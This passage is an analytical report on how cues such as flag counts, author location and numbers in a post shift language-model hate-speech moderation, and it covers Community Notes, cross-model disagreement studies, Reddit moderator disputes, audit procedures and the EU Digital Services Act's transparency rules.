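The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) is more cautious. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, points out that such systems assume a diverse group of independent people who rate in good faith. It advises Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data show that the safeguards work, and to test for coordinated manipulation before each launch. In its response, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta says it is implementing the board's first recommendation in part.

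### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Requiring support from both sides makes manipulation harder because a group that shares one viewpoint can't publish a note alone. But Laprevotte cites research in which accounts gained influence by pretending to agree across party lines. A group can also block agreement more easily than it can create it, since it may be enough to withhold one side's support.

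The rule works less well where the important divisions don't fit on a single scale. The Oversight Board warns that politics, religion, ethnicity, language and caste may all divide a society at once. Groups that disagree about politics could then agree on a note that is misleading about a minority, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

This would be a serious problem if a platform used the same rule for flags on hateful posts. Suppose a post insults a small religious group in a way that mostly its own members recognise. Their flags may be correct, but the post would stay up if the platform required support from other groups. Agreement across viewpoints is therefore stronger evidence for a flag than lack of agreement is against it. A platform could send posts flagged by only one group to human moderators instead of leaving them up automatically.

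### Hiding the count until the model has judged the text

The simplest way to keep the flag count from influencing how a model reads a post is to leave the count out of the prompt. The platform can combine the flags with the model's judgement afterwards. Suppose a model that sees only the text gives a post a 30% chance of being hateful, or odds of 3 to 7. One flag from the user in the first example multiplies those odds by 6, giving 18 to 7, or a probability of 72%.

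If the model sees the flag too, the platform may count it twice. The model could raise its estimate from 30% to 72% because of the flag. If the platform then applied the flag again, the odds would rise to 108 to 7, a probability of 94%, without any new evidence.

The separate calculation requires that the model's probabilities be well calibrated and that the model and the users not tend to make the same mistakes. For instance, both might misread a reclaimed slur as an insult, and a flag would then add less evidence than the calculation assumes. The platform can correct for this by measuring how informative flags are among posts to which the model gave similar probabilities.

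Li and Bakker show that hiding the crowd's verdict is practical. Their note-writing model received no existing notes, ratings or decisions, so it could not repeat what others had written. Users had already flagged every post it received, but it still declined to write notes for about 29% of them because they were unlikely to seem misleading. In Collaborative Notes, by contrast, Grok sees the comments and existing notes before it writes. This gives it useful information that a separate model would lack, but it also makes agreement between Grok and the earlier notes weaker evidence that either is right.

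Comments can contain both facts and opinions, so a platform may not want to hide them from the model permanently. It could have the model judge a post alone, save that verdict, and then have the model judge it again with any new facts or sources from users, but without the number of people who support them. Comparing the two verdicts would show where the users' material changed the judgement, and moderators could check whether it justified the change.

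## Consequences for automated moderation

Flags are only one cue that can affect what happens to a post. Suppose a user in Australia writes that 90% of a party's voters are parasites, and several people flag it. The table shows how the post moves through an automated system.

| Stage | What the platform does | Cue that may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | Attaches the author's country, language and account age | Location |
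| Text | Passes the post to the model | The party's name and the figure of 90% |
| Written policy | Supplies the rules, perhaps with an instruction to apply Australian standards or to judge as a typical user | Country or persona |
| Flag record | Attaches the number or share of users who reported the post | Claimed majority |
| Decision threshold | Removes the post if the model's probability is above a limit | No new cue, but earlier shifts may push the post over the limit |

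If the limit for removal is 0.80 and the model would give the text alone a probability of 0.77, a combined increase of 0.04 from the country and the flags is enough for the platform to remove the post.

Masud and colleagues point out that platforms already hold location data and counts of likes and flags, so these cues are easy to add. Some moderators act on such data without a language model. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) found that the reasons stated for removals in Reddit moderation logs included a high number of reports and the age of the author's account.

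### Identical sentences in seven systems

The choice of model can matter more than a cue. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of them hateful. They used the same 7,668 hateful sentences for each of 125 groups, changing only the group's name. Four of the systems were general language models from 2024. The other three were OpenAI's moderation service, Mistral's moderation service, and Google's Perspective, which scores how toxic a text is.

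On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. The table gives the average scores for two groups in six of the systems.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
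| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The standard deviation of the scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems differed most over groups defined by education, interests or social class, and least over those defined by sexual orientation, gender or race.

Scores alone do not show how two services' decisions differ. OpenAI's service seems to flag a text when its score passes 0.40, and Mistral's when it passes 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would count as hateful in the first and harmless in the second. Comparing groups within one service avoids this problem. OpenAI's service gave the same sentences almost twice the score when they were about Christians rather than "woke people". That could be a defensible policy, since many platforms protect religion but not political opinion. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of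 hate speech, so part of the disagreement may be about which groups the rules should protect. A platform can settle that question in its written policy, although definitions do not reliably improve a model's labels.

The systems also disagreed about friendly sentences. When a sentence praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, depending on the slur, while OpenAI's service averaged between 0.02 and 0.14. For praise of Ku Klux Klan members, Mistral's service gave a score above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.03. Mistral's service apparently relied more on the group's name than on what the sentence said about the group.

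Large platforms do not disclose which models they use. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching considers it "highly likely" that they use or are considering these systems or similar ones. Newer models may agree with each other more, but the eight open models in the 2026 study of Singaporean comments still agreed only moderately. A platform therefore can't assume that the results of a cue test on one model apply to another.

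### Posts that divide moderators

Human moderators often disagree too. The Reddit logs cover 4.3 million actions by people and bots in 24 communities, all from before December 2022. Alipour and colleagues called a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. The share may differ elsewhere, because these communities had chosen to publish their logs and many discuss politics.

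In many of the disputes, people were correcting crude software. A bot acted first and a person last in 87% of disputes, and the person usually restored what the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". The exact share due to bots is uncertain, since Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of disputed cases involved only people.

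The researchers then showed a community's rules and a comment to six language models, including GPT-5 Mini, and asked them whether to approve or remove the comment. They treated the last action in the log as the correct answer. The table shows the results for the best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Random guessing would score about 50, because the sample had equal numbers of approvals and removals.

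| Type of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Only people involved, no dispute | 61 |
| A bot and a person disagreed | 59 |
| People disagreed with one another | 51 |
| A bot involved, no dispute | 51 |

The model did little better than chance on comments that people had disagreed about. Alipour and colleagues infer that these cases are inherently hard and that better models may not be enough. However, a comment's text often doesn't contain the reason for its removal. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators were reviewing a whole thread, and a model given only one comment doesn't have that information. The last moderator to act in a dispute may also have been wrong.

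Cues mainly change close calls, and a post that divides people is probably a close call for a model too. More context might therefore help with disputed posts, but a misleading cue could also do the most damage there.

### Small shifts at scale

Suppose a platform judges 10 million posts a day, and a cue can change the judgement only for the 5% that are borderline, or 500,000 posts. An excess change rate of 1 in 100 would then alter 5,000 decisions a day, and a rate of 6 in 100 would alter 30,000, or about 11 million a year.

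The two rates come from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the tests of claimed majorities. The rates for borderline posts could be higher, since those tests also included easy comparisons. The assumed volume is realistic. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million moderation actions that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported for the second half of 2025. That is 3.4 million a day, not including posts that the platforms judged and left alone.

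The harm also depends on whom the errors affect. If 5,000 altered decisions are spread evenly, they make up 1% of borderline decisions everywhere. If they all fall on a region that writes a tenth of the posts, they make up 10% of the borderline decisions there. Someone there who writes 20 borderline posts in a year would have an 88% chance of at least one altered decision, compared with 18% if the errors were spread evenly.

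Errors against one political party also distort public debate. If a platform wrongly removes 5,000 posts, its overall accuracy is the same whichever party's supporters wrote them. If the posts are split evenly between supporters of two equally active parties, readers still see the two sides in roughly the right proportion. If they all come from supporters of one party, that party loses part of its audience, and restoring the posts after an election does not undo the effect.

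One advantage of concentrated errors is that they probably share a cause that the platform can fix, but the platform will find it only if it examines regions and parties separately.

### One standard or local standards

A difference between regions may also be intentional. The best argument for a single standard is that people in different countries read the same posts, so when an Australian replies to a Singaporean, it is unclear which country's standard should apply. A single standard is also easier to explain and test, and it can protect minorities in places where most people are hostile to them.

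A word can be a slur in one country and meaningless in another, and a supposedly universal standard may be the standard of one country. Without a country cue, GPT-4 agreed most closely with American annotators.

Platforms also have to follow national laws. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company restricted over 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram under local laws in the second half of 2025, down from more than 35 million in the first half. Automated blocks in Indonesia accounted for much of the decrease. A platform can obey a country's law by blocking a post only there, without changing its rules for everyone else. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), a think tank's critique of the EU's law on online platforms, warns that when companies instead standardise their practices across jurisdictions, the strictest rules tend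 to prevail.

Putting a country's name in the prompt is a poor way to apply local standards. It leaves unclear whether the model should enforce the country's law, recognise local insults or imitate local opinion, and in most tests it did not bring verdicts closer to local labels. A platform could instead write each legal restriction as an explicit rule for the country concerned, give the model a glossary of local slurs, and keep the rest of its policy the same everywhere. The people who write the policy would still have to decide how much local opinion should count on subjects such as blasphemy.

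### How to audit a system for cues

A platform can find out how much cues affect its own system with the following procedure:

1. Collect recent posts from every region and political side of interest, including many borderline ones.
2. Judge each post twice with the base prompt to measure how many verdicts change by chance.
3. Add one cue at a time, in the wording and position that the live system uses. Repeat the test with an irrelevant sentence of the same form.
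4. Test cues in the text by changing only the party's name or the number. Ask people from both sides whether the two versions are equally offensive.
5. Count changes to "hateful" and changes to "harmless" separately for each region and political side, and compare them with the chance changes.
6. Have moderators who can't see the cue judge the posts whose verdicts changed, to find out whether the cue corrected errors or caused them.
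7. Repeat the audit whenever the model, policy, prompt or threshold changes.

Testing one cue at a time shows which cue changes the judgement, but it misses combinations. A country might affect the judgement only when the prompt also contains a high flag count. The platform should also compare the complete live prompt with the text alone.

The audit has to be large to detect small effects. If 4% of verdicts change when the platform repeats the base prompt and 5% change with the cue, the difference is 1 percentage point. With 1,000 posts, the 95% interval for that difference extends about 1.8 points in each direction, so the result could easily be due to chance. Reducing that margin to half a point takes roughly 13,000 posts for each group the platform wants to assess. This is feasible because counting changes requires no human labels. People only have to judge the posts whose verdicts changed,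 or a sample of them.

A model can also change without the platform's knowledge. Fasching and Lelkes used OpenAI's service through the model name "omni-moderation-latest", which isn't tied to a fixed version. A platform that uses such a name should repeat a short audit regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

### What each safeguard costs

If an audit finds a harmful effect, the platform has several options.

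| Option | Benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the country, source or flag count | The field cannot affect the verdict | Relevant facts disappear too |
| Judge the post before and after showing the cue | The platform sees which verdicts the cue changes | Every post needs two judgements |
| Mask numbers in the post | Irrelevant numbers and invented percentages cannot act as cues | Some posts lose their meaning |
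| Send changed verdicts to people | A person can decide whether the cue was relevant | Staff time, and errors that the cue does not affect go unnoticed |
| Combine several models | The peculiarities of one model count for less | Higher cost, and biases that the models share remain |

Telling the model to ignore the cue failed in tests of anchoring, and fine-tuning clearly reduced the effect of national personas in only one of three models, so neither is a dependable alternative.

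Leaving a field out is simple and works well for information that should never affect the judgement, such as the country of a user who has only asked for a text to be rated. It works less well when the field helps to interpret the post, as with reclaimed slurs. The text may also reveal the omitted information, for example through dialect or the name of a town.

Masking numbers is the most damaging option for moderation. Neo-Nazis use 88 as a code for "Heil Hitler", and a model given a blank instead will miss the meaning. Nor can a model check a false claim about crime statistics without the statistics. It makes more sense to mask numbers only in an audit, to find which verdicts depend on them, and then review those posts.

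A platform would need many reviewers to have a person check every changed verdict. In the illustration above, an excess of 6 in 100 on top of chance changes of 4 in 100 would produce about 50,000 changed verdicts a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take over 800 hours, a full day's work for about 100 people. A platform could limit review to posts with many readers or to cues that the audit found harmful. Reviewers should first judge the post without the cue, because a high flag count may influence them too. For the hardest cases, Alipour and colleagues suggest asking several moderators or a more experienced one.

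A sensible default is to judge the text without the author's country or the flag count, and to add a fact only when the written policy explains why it matters. Only posts to which such a fact applies then need the second judgement, so most posts are judged just once.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also break these indicators down by official language. The Act does not require platforms to report how cues such as location, political framing and numbers affect the tools' judgements.

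*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies three measures: accuracy, precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught). The first reports in the new format covered the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' overall figures, shown here as percentages.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
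|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 |
| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 |
| TikTok | 92 | 98 | 94 |
| X | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| YouTube (excluding adverts) | 99 | 86 | 0.15 |

Facebook's figures show that accuracy can be a poor measure of a moderation system. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 posts break the rules, and a system catches 26 of them, misses 24 and wrongly removes one harmless post. Its recall is 52% and its precision is 96%, but its accuracy is 99.75%, which rounds to 100%, because almost all posts are harmless and the system leaves them up. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have calculated it differently from the others.

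The European Commission expects the common format for DSA transparency reports to make platforms easier to compare (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The breakdown by language is still patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

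Even complete figures would not show how a cue affects verdicts, because the errors it corrects and the errors it introduces can cancel out. The language breakdown could show that a system works badly in Hungarian, but it combines German posts from Austria with those from Germany. The template has no breakdown by the politics of a post's author or by the group the post attacks.

Appeals are an incomplete measure of moderation errors, because some people and groups are more likely to appeal than others. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes a period in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals increased, but not by how much. A region whose users rarely appeal could have many errors but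 few successful appeals.

Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to tell an affected user which facts and circumstances it relied on and whether it used automated means. If the number of flags changed the decision, the explanation should arguably include it, but the platform may not know that it had this effect without an audit. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform can't leave those decisions entirely to a model.

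Outsiders cannot run the audit with public data. The EU's database of moderation decisions doesn't contain the posts, so researchers can't resubmit them to a model with a different cue. They also can't reliably tell which decisions were automated. For example, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their transparency reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Article 40 gives vetted researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, and Davy suggests they could use it to examine companies' internal error measures. To test the effect of cues, they would need to request the verdicts with and without each cue, along with the prompts that produced them.
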